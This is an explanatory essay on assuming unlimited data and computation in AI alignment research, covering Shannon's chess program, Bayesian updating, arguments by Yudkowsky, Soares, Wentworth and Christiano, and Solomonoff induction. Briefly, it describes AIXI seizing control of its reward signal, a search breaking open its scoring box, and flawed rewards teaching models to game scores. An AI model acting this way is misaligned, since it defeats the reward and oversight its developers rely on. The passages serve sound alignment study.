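# Assuming unlimited data and computation in AI alignment research

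## What it means to solve a problem in principle

Some AI alignment researchers use unbounded analysis to find the hard parts of their subject. They assume unlimited data and computing power, look for a program that would solve the problem, and study the obstacles that remain. AI alignment is the problem of building AI systems that pursue what people want them to pursue, including systems too capable for people to check step by step. This is separate from the problem of making AI capable, since a system can be very good at reaching the wrong goals.

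The method depends on the distinction between solving a problem in principle and solving it on a machine that someone could build. Computer chess is the usual example, because the two solutions came 47 years apart.

### Poe's argument against a chess machine

In 1769, by Edgar Allan Poe's dating, the Hungarian Baron Kempelen built an automaton that appeared to play chess. A figure in Turkish dress sat at a large box, and the exhibitor opened its doors to show the audience wheels and levers. Johann Maelzel later owned the device and toured the United States with it. Poe saw it in Richmond, Virginia, and in April 1836 he published an essay in the Southern Literary Messenger in which he correctly concluded that a man was hiding inside.

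Some of Poe's evidence came from watching the automaton closely. It moved at irregular intervals, for instance, and the drapery on its left shoulder stirred about two seconds before the arm did. But Poe also had an argument that didn't depend on observation, which Pollin (1997) reprints in *April 1836 (Texts)*. He compared the automaton with Charles Babbage's calculating machine. Each step in a calculation follows necessarily from the one before, so one can imagine gears that carry the whole sequence through to the answer, but in chess no move follows necessarily from the previous one. Different spectators would advise different moves, and even if the automaton's own moves were fixed in advance, its opponent's free choices would disrupt them. Poe thought this proved a priori that a mind had to be directing the pieces.

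He was right that a game of chess branches at every move, and the branching is why it takes so much computation. But he wrongly assumed that a mechanism can follow only one path, when it could work through all of them. The machine he had in mind probably contributed to this mistake. History of Information identifies it as Babbage's Difference Engine No. 1, which computed mathematical tables. Babbage didn't include conditional branching, where the result of one operation determines which comes next, until a later design, the Analytical Engine.

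### Shannon's program and Deep Blue

Poe lacked the idea of a game tree. Shannon (1950), in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, described how a machine could use one to play perfectly. The machine lists every legal move from the present position, then every reply to each of those, and continues until every line of play has ended. Every line ends because a game is drawn after fifty moves without a capture or a pawn move. (Shannon put the longest possible game at 6,350 moves.) The machine marks each final position +1 if White has won, 0 for a draw and −1 if Black has won. It then works backwards, giving each position with White to move the highest mark among the positions it can lead to, and each position with Black to move the lowest. When the marks reach the present position, White plays the move with the highest mark. Someone with enough patience could carry out this procedure without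 understanding chess.

Shannon estimated that a typical chess position has about 30 legal moves, so one move by each side gives roughly 1,000 continuations. Over a game of 40 moves, that comes to 1,000⁴⁰, or 10¹²⁰ lines of play. He wrote that a machine handling one line every microsecond would need more than 10⁹⁰ years to choose its first move. This greatly understates the time, since 10¹²⁰ microseconds is about 3 × 10¹⁰⁶ years. Hsu (2025), in *Shannon's 1950 chess paper*, puts the speed-up from modern machines at about 10⁸, which still leaves some 10⁹⁸ years.

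Shannon's procedure is an *unbounded solution*, a fully specified program that would solve the problem if computing power were unlimited, even though no real computer could run it. A *bounded solution* solves the problem on a computer that could be built.

The program "work out how good each legal move is, then play the best one" is not fully specified. No hardware can run it until someone gives a method for evaluating moves. Shannon's backward marking provides that method.

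Some games can be solved by a much shorter rule. In Nim, two players take turns removing matches from one of several piles, and whoever takes the last match wins. If the pile sizes are written in binary, one above the other, and every column contains an even number of ones, the player about to move will lose against correct play. For example, piles of 1, 2 and 3 become 01, 10 and 11, which have two ones in each column, so the player about to move will lose. A rule like this is both an unbounded solution and a bounded one. Shannon knew of no such rule for chess and doubted that anyone would find one.

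Shannon therefore sketched a bounded approach in the same paper. It keeps the tree and the backward marking, but stops the search after a few moves and replaces the exact marks with a rough score that counts 9 for a queen, 5 for a rook, 3 for a bishop or knight, and 1 for a pawn, with small corrections for weak pawns and freedom of movement. Looking three moves ahead for each side still means scoring about 10⁹ positions, which takes more than 16 minutes per move at a microsecond each. The method also plays badly, because the search may stop in the middle of an exchange of queens. So Shannon proposed following checks and captures further than quiet moves, scoring only settled positions, and skipping lines that looked pointless.

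In May 1997 IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the reigning world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in a match by 3.5 to 2.5. It evaluated 200 million positions a second, according to IBM's history *Deep Blue*, but speed was only part of the reason it won. The 1996 version examined 100 million positions a second and looked nine to eleven moves ahead, according to the Computer History Museum's *Challenging the World Champion*. At that speed it could examine 18 billion positions in three minutes, which at 30 moves per position would cover the full tree to a depth of only about seven single moves. It could look further because programmers had found ways to search less of the tree. One of the most important was alpha-beta pruning, which drops a line of play as soon as one reply proves it worse than an alternative already examined. Shannon's 1950 paper contains no such method, so a solution in principle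 had still left real discoveries to be made.

Poe had one more argument, and it looks different once the two kinds of solution are apart. A true chess machine, he wrote, would always win, because the principle that lets a machine play one game would extend to winning all of them. Maelzel's automaton sometimes lost, so it was no machine. Shannon called this a non sequitur. Poe was in effect expecting of a machine in a Richmond exhibition room something close to what the full game tree would deliver. (Not even perfect play would guarantee a win. If the opening position is a draw, as Shannon thought the record of master games suggested, a faultless opponent can always hold it.)

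### What "unlimited" can mean

Discussions of unbounded analysis often conflate three assumptions, but a result can depend on one without depending on the others.

The mildest assumption is that computation is unlimited but finite. Shannon's search fits this assumption because it would stop with an answer after a definite number of steps. Yudkowsky (2016), in *Unphysically large finite computer*, guesses that a clever civilisation might get 10¹⁰⁰ computations out of the whole universe, which is fewer than Shannon's 10¹²⁰ lines of play. The finite computations that theorists imagine can be far larger still, with 10 to the power 10¹⁰⁰ steps or more.

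Hypercomputation is a stronger assumption. Some questions have definite answers that no ordinary program can reliably produce, however long it runs. The standard example is the halting problem, which asks whether a given program will ever stop. Running the program for a trillion steps settles the question only if it stops in that time. Otherwise it may stop at the next step or never, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no single program gets the answer right in every case. In *Hypercomputer*, Yudkowsky (2016) uses the title term for an imaginary device that answers such questions, and considers it exceptionally unlikely that physics allows one. Two ideals prominent in alignment theory, the predictor called Solomonoff induction and the agent called AIXI, would need a hypercomputer to run exactly. The difference between a hypercomputer and an enormous finite computer hardly matters in practice,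 since nobody can build either, but it can matter a lot mathematically because infinite cases have pitfalls of their own. Yudkowsky considers it a possible improvement when a problem that needed a hypercomputer is reduced to one that needs only an enormous finite computer.

The remaining assumption concerns the agent's setting, not its computing power. Theorists often place their agents in unrealistic settings, where the agent knows the rules of its environment perfectly or is big enough to simulate all of it. The environment doesn't change while the agent thinks, and nothing in it can affect the agent's workings except through the agent's official inputs. A faster computer doesn't provide these conditions, which can all hold for a toy program in a simulated maze on an ordinary laptop.

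Chess meets these conditions without anyone having to assume them. The rules are known and complete, the opponent waits (within the limits of the clock), and no move on the board can rewrite the computer's program. Unlimited finite computation is therefore enough to solve it. This makes chess a clear example, but an unusually easy one. A machine that acts in the physical world has to learn how its surroundings work, deal with events that happen while it is computing, and run on hardware that its own actions might damage.

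### Learning from data

Chess also needs no data, since the rules contain everything relevant. Most tasks do need data, and the standard mathematical account of learning from data is Bayesian updating. It begins with a *prior*, meaning the probabilities that someone gives to a set of hypotheses before seeing any data. When an observation comes in, multiply the probability of each hypothesis by the probability that the observation would have had if the hypothesis were true, then rescale the results so that they add up to 1. In symbols, for a hypothesis H and data D,

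P(H | D) = P(D | H) × P(H) / P(D).

Poe's automaton can serve as an example, with invented numbers. A visitor to the exhibition assigns a probability of 50% to a pure machine and 50% to a hidden man. The visitor believes, as Poe did, that a pure machine would win every game, and assumes that a man would win 80% of the time. The automaton wins three games in a row. Multiplying each starting probability by the chance of three wins gives 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 for the machine and 0.5 × 0.8³ = 0.256 for the man. Rescaled to add up to 1, these give the machine a probability of about 66%. Then the automaton loses. The visitor gave a pure machine no chance of losing, so its probability drops to zero, and no later wins can raise it.

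Shannon's objection to Poe amounts to saying that he left out the hypothesis of an imperfect machine. Suppose the visitor had started with a probability of 25% for a perfect machine, 25% for an imperfect machine that wins 80% of its games, and 50% for a man who also wins 80%. After one loss, these are multiplied by 0, 0.2 and 0.2. Once normalized, the probabilities are zero for the perfect machine, one third for the imperfect machine and two thirds for the man.

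Further games will never change those last two figures, because unlimited data can overwhelm a prior only where the hypotheses assign different probabilities to the data. These two hypotheses give every result the same probability, so after a million games the odds are still one to two, as they were in the prior. The visitor needs another kind of evidence, such as a look inside the box, or else has to accept whichever hypothesis the prior favoured.

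### How the method entered alignment research

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, set out the method in an essay on unbounded analysis whose central example is Poe and Shannon. In his view, alignment was still at Poe's stage because nobody could write a program that would be a benevolent AI, even on a computer too large to physically exist. He proposed looking for unbounded solutions to parts of that problem.

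Nate Soares, who then led the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gave the fullest statement of how it chose its problems in a 2015 post. MIRI's researchers asked what they would still be unable to solve even if the challenge were far simpler, for example if they had plenty of computing power and a very simple goal. They kept the problems that allowed productive mathematical work straight away, that ordinary AI research was unlikely to cover, and that people could not safely hand over to a machine without solving them first. Soares did not intend anyone to run the resulting programs, just as Deep Blue's engineers did not run Shannon's full search. He acknowledged that the controversial part of the approach was its claim that problems found this way would matter for the safety of future AI, whatever its design.

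Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, applied the same relaxation to human values. The task in his goal inference problem is to write a program that works out what a person wants, given unlimited computing power and complete knowledge of what that person would do in every situation. Christiano called this the easy version of the problem and argued that it was still hard. John Wentworth's short 2020 reference post stated the general rule, summarizing reasoning already common in the field. Under this rule, anything that more data or computation would fix counts as easy, and the hard parts of alignment are expected to be among the failures that remain.

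## The argument for removing the limits

Wentworth's rule combines a point of logic with a judgement about priorities. The logic is easy to accept, but the judgement needs evidence. Both concern the *relaxed problem*, which is the original problem with a constraint removed, here the limits on data and computation. The argument has five steps:

1. A program that solves a problem within the limits also solves it without them, because it can leave the extra data and computing power unused.
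2. So if no program solves the relaxed problem, no program solves the original.
3. Data and computation are becoming cheap, so people will probably fix whatever more of them can fix.
4. The hard subproblems should shape a plan, because a planner can fit the easy ones in around them.
5. So alignment researchers should begin with the subproblems that would stay hard without any limits.

### What the logic establishes

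The first two steps hold for any problem. Let S be the set of programs that solve it and L the set of programs that stay within the limits. A bounded solution belongs to both sets, so if S is empty, no bounded solution exists.

A problem that can be solved with unlimited computation may still be impossible to solve with limited computation. For example, a short program could print every line of play in chess on a large enough computer, but by Shannon's and Yudkowsky's estimates there are more lines than the whole universe could compute. If they are right, the task can be done only with the limits removed. Playing chess perfectly may or may not be like this, since nobody has found a way to do it with limited computation, but nobody has ruled out a short rule like the one for Nim.

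Alignment researchers rarely have a proof that a relaxed problem has no solution. Usually they just don't know of a solution, and one may still exist. Poe knew of no program for chess in 1836, even though one was possible. Still, any program that solves the original problem with limited data and computation also solves the relaxed one, so people who don't know how to solve the relaxed problem today don't know how to solve the original either. But this doesn't show which they will solve first. Someone working on an ordinary computer might find a practical program that solves both.

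The relaxation must also leave the rest of the problem unchanged. When Yudkowsky described the kind of agent that researchers can already specify by brute force, he gave unlimited computing power to the agent but not to its environment. If the environment contained rivals with unlimited computing power, a program that coped with ordinary rivals might fail against them. Coping with these rivals would be a different and possibly harder problem, and the first step wouldn't apply to it.

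### Why the hard parts should come first

Wentworth used the example of a road trip to argue for the judgement about priorities. Someone driving from New York to Los Angeles can choose the fastest or prettiest roads and leave petrol stations for later, because petrol stations are everywhere. The driver of an electric car has to plan around charging stations from the start. Hard subproblems have the most influence on a plan because solving them leaves the planner with few other choices.

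The example also shows how the reasoning could go wrong. The driver of the petrol car can ignore fuel only if the best road has stations along it. If that road crosses a long enough desert, the driver needs another route. Likewise, a researcher who ignores limits on data and computation needs a reason to think the solution will still work, at least roughly, once those limits apply.

Wentworth counted prediction among the problems that enough data and computation would solve, because researchers already know how to predict a set of data as well as anyone could, given enough of both. They could apply Bayesian updating to low-level physics models, which describe the world as particles or fields and have no built-in concepts of people, trees or values. Or they could approximate Solomonoff induction, which treats every program as a hypothesis and gives shorter programs more weight. He suggested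 asking what would still go wrong with an AI system that modelled the world in one of these ways, though he didn't expect anyone to build such a system.

Wentworth also made what he called an interface argument, drawn from ordinary data science. Prediction problems have a standard form, with libraries, algorithms, theory and specialists for dealing with them. Once someone has put a task into that form, other people can work on it until they solve it. The hard part is turning what a client really wants into a prediction problem and collecting the right data. Wentworth remarked that clients rarely arrive with the data in hand and a problem that needs only prediction.

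If he is right, alignment researchers can first design a system around an ideal predictor, then replace the ideal with a neural network and check whether the network predicts well enough for the design to work. The replacement is simple only if the rest of the design uses only the predictions. A design that requires finding a particular concept inside the predictor depends on how the predictor works, and a neural network may work differently from the ideal.

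Soares similarly divided the open problems in AI into those that researchers know how to solve in principle but not in practice, and those that nobody could solve even by brute force. MIRI chose to work on the second class. He put computer vision in the first class and described a brute-force solution. An indestructible box displays a scene, asks questions about it and scores the answers. The program treats every possible computer program, up to some length, as a hypothesis about the box. It discards the hypotheses that conflict with what it has seen, weights the rest by simplicity, and gives the answers that they predict will score highest. The box has to be indestructible because an exhaustive search for high scores would very likely find a way to break it open and change the scoring. His example of the second class was a Jupiter-sized computer whose only task is to make as much diamond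 as possible, because nobody could write its program.

MIRI's preference for problems that ordinary AI research would neglect gives alignment researchers a reason to set prediction aside that doesn't depend on Wentworth's assumption of abundant computation. Companies already pay large numbers of people to improve prediction, so alignment researchers can leave it to them, however much computation it takes.

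Soares also appealed to history. Alan Turing and Alonzo Church developed a theory of computation before there were electronic computers, and Andrey Kolmogorov gave probability theory formal foundations after centuries in which mathematicians' reasoning had led to paradoxes. These cases show that theory can come first and prove useful later, but not how often it does, because Soares picked successes. Computing is also a less clear example than he suggested, since Charles Babbage had designed a general-purpose machine, with practical uses in mind, about a century before Turing's theory.

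The argument is about where researchers should look first, since they can't count on advanced AI turning out aligned by default. It is not a forecast that alignment will fail. Wentworth put the chance of alignment by default at 20% or more.

### Is prediction becoming cheap?

AI companies measure predictive power by pretraining loss. Pretraining is the first stage in building a language model, when the model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in an enormous body of text. The loss, also called log-perplexity, is the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next in text it had not seen. A lower loss means better predictions.

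*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), by OpenAI's chief scientist, describes most AI techniques as ways of harnessing the intelligence that comes from training a predictor on a very large amount of data, which is close to what Wentworth assumed. In November 2026 Pachocki published the loss of OpenAI's models on code that the company had kept out of training. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and a later model at about 0.76 began to settle open problems in mathematics, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*. If these losses use natural logarithms, the typical probability that a model gave to the correct token rose from 37% to 40% and then to 47%.

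Most of the improvement is recent. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fitted two straight lines to the data for METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast.

The exact slope is open to doubt. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger thezvi noted that the figures may not correct for a change in how OpenAI's models split text into tokens, and that the philosopher Toby Ord suspected the curve's shape was an artefact of measurement. thezvi doubted Ord's explanation, but OpenAI acknowledges that its set of test data is small. Nobody knows the lowest loss that any predictor could reach, so the curve shows that prediction is improving but not how far it still is from the ideal. OpenAI itself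 lists this as a weakness, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026).

Better prediction could also require more resources. OpenAI credits the 2026 acceleration mainly to long-term investment in research and computing power, and only partly to automation, as Free Press Journal also reports. So the loss curve alone can't show that prediction needs fewer resources as it improves.

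Anthropic's disclosures from December 2026 are more direct evidence of how much computation training takes. Most of the Claude models it released that year took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and many took far fewer, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report. Some of them had advanced the frontier of AI capability. Co-founder Sam McCandlish said that outsiders generally overestimated the company's use of computation and that much of the recent progress had come from better algorithms, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*. The 10²⁶ figure covers only most of the models, so the largest may have used more, as Vladimir Nesov pointed out in a reply to backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*.

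Better algorithms don't remove the need for big computers, because many algorithms are much more efficient only at large scale. Davidson (2026) illustrates this with invented numbers in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* A technique might make training 1.1 times as efficient in a run of 10²⁰ operations and 4 times as efficient in a run of 10²⁵. A company would have to pay for the larger run to get the larger saving.

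This evidence supports the premise, but in a different form from Wentworth's. He had in mind problems that people can solve by adding data and computation, while much of the recent progress came from new ideas about algorithms. For setting priorities, the source of the progress matters less than whether somebody else will supply it, and AI companies seem likely to. According to thezvi, Microsoft tested one of its own base models on OpenAI's data and got a loss of 0.819, close to that of the base model of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. With several companies competing to improve prediction, alignment researchers have little to add to that work.

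Prediction is only part of what makes an AI system capable, however. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, pointed out that pretraining loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model learns from rewards to solve scientific problems, write code and act as an assistant. A large gain in ability can therefore come with almost no gain in prediction. In figures that IT之家 took from Kaplan's post, OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 both had a loss of about 0.904 and o3 had 0.902, but they scored 127, 142.5 and 149 on Anthropic's version of an index that combines many tests of ability. GPT-4.5 predicted better than all three, with a loss of 0.876, but scored only 137.

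That fits Wentworth's interface argument better than the view that equates capability with predictive power. Reinforcement learning requires someone to specify what counts as success, and Kaplan warned that flawed rewards can teach a model to maximize its score or pursue the wrong goals. The difficulty then lies in turning what people want into a problem a machine can work on, as Wentworth expected.

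The premise is weakest on data. None of these figures measures the supply of data. Buying more chips doesn't make people write more text, although a better algorithm can learn more from existing text. Wentworth's account of data science treats collecting the right data as one of the hard parts, which is hard to reconcile with calling data cheap. Text in bulk may be cheap while the relevant records remain scarce. For example, no archive records what a person would choose in every possible situation, yet Christiano's goal inference problem assumes that exactly this data is available. A researcher who assumes unlimited data should therefore say which data, because the assumption can include data that no amount of money would buy.

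### Reasons that don't need cheap computation

Yudkowsky gave four reasons for working without limits, and he could hold all of them even if computers never improved again.

His main reason for removing the limits is that doing so exposes confusion in the simplest setting. A programmer might build a chess program's board display before noticing that nobody has explained how to judge a move. Trying to outline the program on a whiteboard would have exposed the gap much sooner. Practical detail can hide the missing idea, so Edgar Allan Poe, who doubted that a machine could play chess, would have learned less from Deep Blue's code than from Claude Shannon's sketch of a chess algorithm.

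An exact specification also settles arguments about what a design would do. AIXI, Marcus Hutter's ideal agent, predicts with a universal prior (the prior used in Solomonoff induction) and picks the actions with the highest expected reward. Hutter defined AIXI completely, so when people pointed out that it would try to seize control of its own reward signal, nobody could reply that they had misunderstood the design, as someone defending a vaguer proposal could.

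Yudkowsky also thought that more powerful systems might behave more like the ideal. Early chess programs made odd moves because of quirks in their algorithms, whereas a modern program seems to a human player to just make good moves. If this holds generally, researchers can learn more about advanced systems than about weak ones by studying the ideal. This is a conjecture, though, and chess may make it look more plausible than it is, because every chess program aims at the same standard of success.

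His remaining reason was that the algorithms of his day couldn't display some of the behaviour that worried him, such as an agent reasoning about how to redesign itself. Researchers could more easily pose such a problem on paper than build a small program that exhibited it. This reason is weaker now. OpenAI's latest models have already had meaningful design input from AI, according to Free Press Journal, so people can study some of this behaviour in working systems.

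Working on paper has a price, which Yudkowsky acknowledged. Nobody can run the program, so certain mistakes are more likely to go unnoticed.

Donald Hobson, commenting on Wentworth's post, saw the assumption of infinite computation less as a way to find the hard parts than as a way to find parts that people can solve without solving the rest. He expected most efficient and comprehensible algorithms to tend towards some simple behaviour as their resources grow. That behaviour is often easier to discover than the efficient algorithm. For example, brute-force search is simpler than backpropagation, which works out how to adjust each connection in a neural network to reduce the network's errors. Once researchers have an algorithm that assumes infinite computation, they can look for finite approximations to it.

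Hobson's version of the argument doesn't require ranking problems by difficulty, so it holds even if computation stays expensive. It does require a path from the infinite algorithm to a finite one. Chess had such a path, because alpha-beta pruning gives the same value for a position as the full search while skipping much of the tree. His own example is less encouraging, because someone who started from brute-force search and kept trimming it would not obviously arrive at backpropagation.

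### Failures that appear only in the limit

Wentworth expected the failures that persist under unlimited data and computation to be the hard ones. One commenter on Wentworth's post raised the opposite case, failures that don't occur in existing algorithms and that theorists expect only in the limit. The standard example is that the universal prior may be malign. Nobody plans to run Solomonoff induction, so it isn't clear how much anyone should worry about this. The commenter thought the key question was whether such a failure would come from scaling up any algorithm or was a quirk of one idealized algorithm.

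Wentworth agreed that his post had underplayed this. The relaxation lets researchers use unlimited computation but doesn't require them to use it in any particular way. If a design can avoid a problem by leaving out Solomonoff induction, the problem is easy, with or without limits. A good candidate for a hard problem is one that nobody knows how to solve by any method, even with infinite data and computation. A relaxed problem can't be harder than the original, so anyone who thinks it seems harder has made a mistake.

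The reply is correct, and it makes the method more laborious. The post recommended asking what goes wrong when a system predicts in one of two specified ways, which a researcher can answer by studying two kinds of predictor. Given the reply, a failure in those predictors only suggests a problem. To call the problem hard, the researcher also has to search for other designs that avoid it and find none, and can stop searching too early.

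### Whether spare computation can mislead

Jacob Cannell, who writes about AI and the brain, raised a related objection in the discussion of MIRI's 2015 post. He wrote that if a problem looks impossibly hard even with vast computing power, the computing power may be what makes it hard. A researcher who assumes unlimited computation naturally imagines an agent that models the world far into the future. The possible futures multiply exponentially, and it becomes almost impossible to define what would be good across all of them. Cannell proposed starting with a small model of the world and extending it together with the values that apply to it. He argued that children must do something like this because human DNA doesn't have room for a complete set of adult values.

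Soares answered that someone with lots of computing power can always choose not to use it, so at worst the extra power makes the problem no easier. He did agree with Cannell that an agent modelling the world from inside it can't extrapolate without limit.

Another participant then said that spare computation might not make a problem literally harder, but that assuming it could direct researchers' attention to the wrong places. Cannell confirmed that he had meant the difficulty of finding the right algorithm. His example was simulating an infinite universe. Assuming unlimited computation may be misleading there, because a good solution computes only what the observer needs to see, as some video games do, and the amount of computation it needs doesn't depend on the size of the universe.

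Soares and Cannell can both be right, because Soares was talking about which solutions exist and Cannell about which ones people find. For example, anyone with unlimited computation could solve Nim by listing every line of play, as Shannon proposed for chess, and would have no reason to write the pile sizes in binary. The rule of leaving an even number of 1s in every binary column would still work, but people would look for it only if their computation were limited.

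Cannell and Soares also disagreed about what kind of knowledge was missing. Cannell compared AI with computer graphics, where engineers combine many approximations and judge them by experiment, and he wanted researchers to test safety the same way. They could begin with perhaps a hundred childlike AI systems and propagate the safest designs as the population grew in size and intelligence. Soares thought testing was essential but insufficient. He cited a 2002 experiment in which Bird and Layzell used an evolutionary search to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a repeating signal. One of the resulting circuits was instead a radio receiver that amplified a signal from a nearby computer. Tests on a simulated circuit board would not have revealed this unless someone had thought to simulate radio waves.

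On approximation, Soares pointed to the expert systems of the 1970s, which reasoned from large collections of hand-written rules. Their builders could have said that the world was too messy for anything else. Then Judea Pearl and others formalized probabilistic graphical models, which represent how uncertain quantities depend on one another, and made a class of improvised methods obsolete. Soares expected more discoveries of that kind. Cannell replied that graphical models had displaced expert systems in only a few fields, such as medical diagnosis, and that neural networks were now replacing them nearly everywhere.

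Soares had wondered whether Cannell expected a future programmer to say that the AI's model of the world came from a big neural net trained for a long time. Pachocki wrote roughly that in 2026, when he described the source of modern AI's intelligence as a simple process that is hard to interpret. Events have favoured Cannell's view of how people would build capable machines, but they haven't settled whether such machines are safe. Soares's point about the radio applies to any system that people obtain by search and don't understand.

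### Solutions that don't help

A relaxed problem can also have a solution that is useless for the original problem. Christiano raised this objection to a definition of alignment that Wei Dai had proposed. Dai's definition called an AI design aligned if it would lead to good outcomes when run with infinite computation. Christiano thought a design could probably meet this standard by learning very accurate emulations of human brains and running them extremely fast. An emulated person would presumably be about as trustworthy as the real one and would have far more time to think. But such a design looks nothing like the approaches Christiano considered promising.

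Dai replied that he saw no difficulty, because people could define "feasibly aligned" for the real world once they agreed on what alignment means without competition or computing limits. Christiano doubted that the idealized definition would help, because it covers only how a system behaves with infinite computation. It would leave out the problems caused by an AI's imperfect models of people, which he considered extremely important in practice. He suggested calling the idealized property "asymptotically aligned".

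The example is a bigger problem for Wentworth's rule than for the logic, which doesn't imply that an unbounded solution would help anyone build a bounded one. Under the rule, anything that more data or computation would fix counts as easy. If fast emulations solve alignment, then all of alignment counts as easy, and the rule can no longer be used to identify the parts that deserve attention.

When an unbounded solution feels like cheating, Yudkowsky's remedy was to state exactly what is wrong with it and add a requirement that rules it out. He applied this to an agent deciding whether to build a successor. With unlimited computation, the agent could simulate the successor exactly to see what it would do. But an agent can exactly simulate only agents smaller than itself, so an agent relying on this method could never build a successor as capable as itself. Yudkowsky therefore required the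 agent to approve its successor without knowing every action the successor would take.

The remedy is safe only when every acceptable bounded solution would meet the new requirement anyway. His requirement passes this test, because a real machine that designs a more capable one can't predict everything the new machine will do. A ban on brain emulations might fail it, because somebody may one day build a safe AI system with the help of emulations, and the ban would exclude that solution from the relaxed problem. The relaxed problem could then be harder than the original, and failing to solve it would no longer show that the original was out of reach.

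## What unlimited data and computation provide

Without limits on data and computation, a researcher can replace the learning part of an AI system with an exact definition. Ray Solomonoff published the central idea in 1964, a way to predict any sequence that a computer program could generate. Marcus Hutter extended it in 2000 to an agent that acts. Neither the predictor nor the agent can run exactly on a real computer, but both are defined precisely enough for mathematicians to prove what they would and wouldn't do.

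### Solomonoff induction

Solomonoff induction is Bayesian updating with every computer program as a hypothesis. The data are a string of 0s and 1s, which could encode a video or a list of chess results. Each hypothesis is that a particular program is printing the string. The predictor gives a probability for the next symbol.

The programs are strings of bits too, written for a universal machine U, meaning a computer that can run any program. A program of ℓ bits gets a weight of 2^(−ℓ), so each extra bit halves the weight. The universal prior of a string x is the total weight of the programs that would print it, as Hutter (2009) explains in *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence*:

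M(x) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(p)), summed over all programs p whose output on U starts with x.

The probability that ℓ fair coin flips spell out a given ℓ-bit program is 2^(−ℓ). M(x) is therefore the probability that U prints a string starting with x when coin flips supply its program.

If every string of bits counted as a program, the weights would add up to infinity, because the 2^ℓ strings of each length ℓ would together contribute 1. The definition avoids this by using a set of programs in which none is the beginning of another. A sequence of coin flips can then begin with at most one program, so the total can't exceed 1. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) derives this limit from Kraft's inequality.

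After the string x, the predicted probability that the next symbol is 1 is M(x1) / M(x), where x1 means x followed by a 1. This is ordinary Bayesian updating. Programs that would have printed something other than x are eliminated, and the others keep their relative weights.

Suppose, with invented lengths, that only three programs exist and that the data so far are 110.

| Length of program | Output | Weight | Probability before any data | Probability after 110 |
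|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 bits | 1111… | 1/32 | 128/145 | 0 |
| 8 bits | 1101… | 1/256 | 16/145 | 16/17 |
| 12 bits | 1100… | 1/4096 | 1/145 | 1/17 |

The 5-bit program starts with a probability of 88%, but the third symbol rules it out. The 8-bit program is four bits shorter than the 12-bit program, so it has 2⁴ = 16 times the weight. Its probability rises to 16/17, or about 94%, which is also the probability that the next symbol is a 1. If the next symbol is a 0, only the 12-bit program is left.

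In the full definition, infinitely many programs fit any finite string, including ones that print the data so far and then something arbitrary. Those programs usually need extra bits to specify where the pattern changes. The shortest programs contribute most of the sum, so M(x) is roughly 2^(−K(x)), where K(x), the Kolmogorov complexity of x, is the length of the shortest program that prints x. K(x) is small for a million 1s in a row and large for a million coin flips, which usually have no description much shorter than the flips themselves.

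Each program prints a fixed string, but the prior can still represent random processes. Hutter shows that M is also a weighted average of probability distributions, including every distribution a program can compute. One of these describes a coin that lands heads 70% of the time.

The predictor's probabilities for the next symbol can add up to less than 1, because some programs print a few symbols and then run forever without printing another. We can interpret the missing probability as the chance that the data stop, or rescale the other probabilities so that they add up to 1.

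### Why the predictor learns

The predictor's main guarantee limits how much worse it can do than any one of its hypotheses. The guarantee uses the same logarithmic loss that AI companies use for language models, but summed over the whole string instead of averaged. *Solomonoff Induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) gives a short proof of the bound for any predictor that averages over a list of hypotheses. If hypothesis i has prior weight w(i), the predictor's total loss on every string exceeds that of hypothesis i by at most −log w(i).

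1. The probabilities of successive symbols multiply to give the probability of the whole string. So a predictor's total loss on x is −log of the probability that it gave to x.
2. Let μᵢ(x) be the probability of x under hypothesis i. The predictor's probability for x is ξ(x) = Σ w(j) μⱼ(x), summed over all hypotheses j. No term is negative, so the sum is at least as large as the single term w(i) μᵢ(x).
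3. Taking negative logarithms gives −log ξ(x) ≤ −log μᵢ(x) − log w(i).

Suppose the 12-bit program in the example is printing the data. The predictor has no loss on the first two symbols, because all three programs agree on them. It gives the third symbol a probability of 17/145, for a loss of 3.1 bits, and the fourth a probability of 1/17, for a loss of 4.1 bits. After that it makes no more mistakes. The total loss is −log₂(1/145), or about 7.2 bits, which is the most the bound allows.

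The bound doesn't grow with the amount of data. With weights of 2^(−ℓ), if the true hypothesis takes a million bits to write down, the predictor's total extra loss is at most a million bits. Over a trillion symbols, the extra loss averages at most a millionth of a bit per symbol.

This inequality holds wherever the data came from, since it only compares the predictor with its own hypotheses. Concluding that the predictions will be good requires an assumption about the source. If the true source is one of the hypotheses, the predicted probabilities converge to the true ones with probability 1. In *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, Leike (2016) explicitly assumes that the data come from an unknown source in a known, countable class. For Solomonoff induction, this means that a program could compute the source's probabilities. The symbols don't have to be independent, and the source's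 behaviour can change over time as long as a program could describe the change.

Nobody knows whether nature satisfies this condition. Sterkenburg thinks it is hard to evaluate the claim that people will only ever encounter computable sequences. If the claim is false, the bound still holds, but the best computable hypothesis may predict badly.

The proof requires only that the prior give every hypothesis a positive weight, so a predictor whose prior favoured some complicated programs over simpler ones would also learn eventually. Sterkenburg therefore doubts that the theory supports Occam's razor, the principle of preferring simpler explanations.

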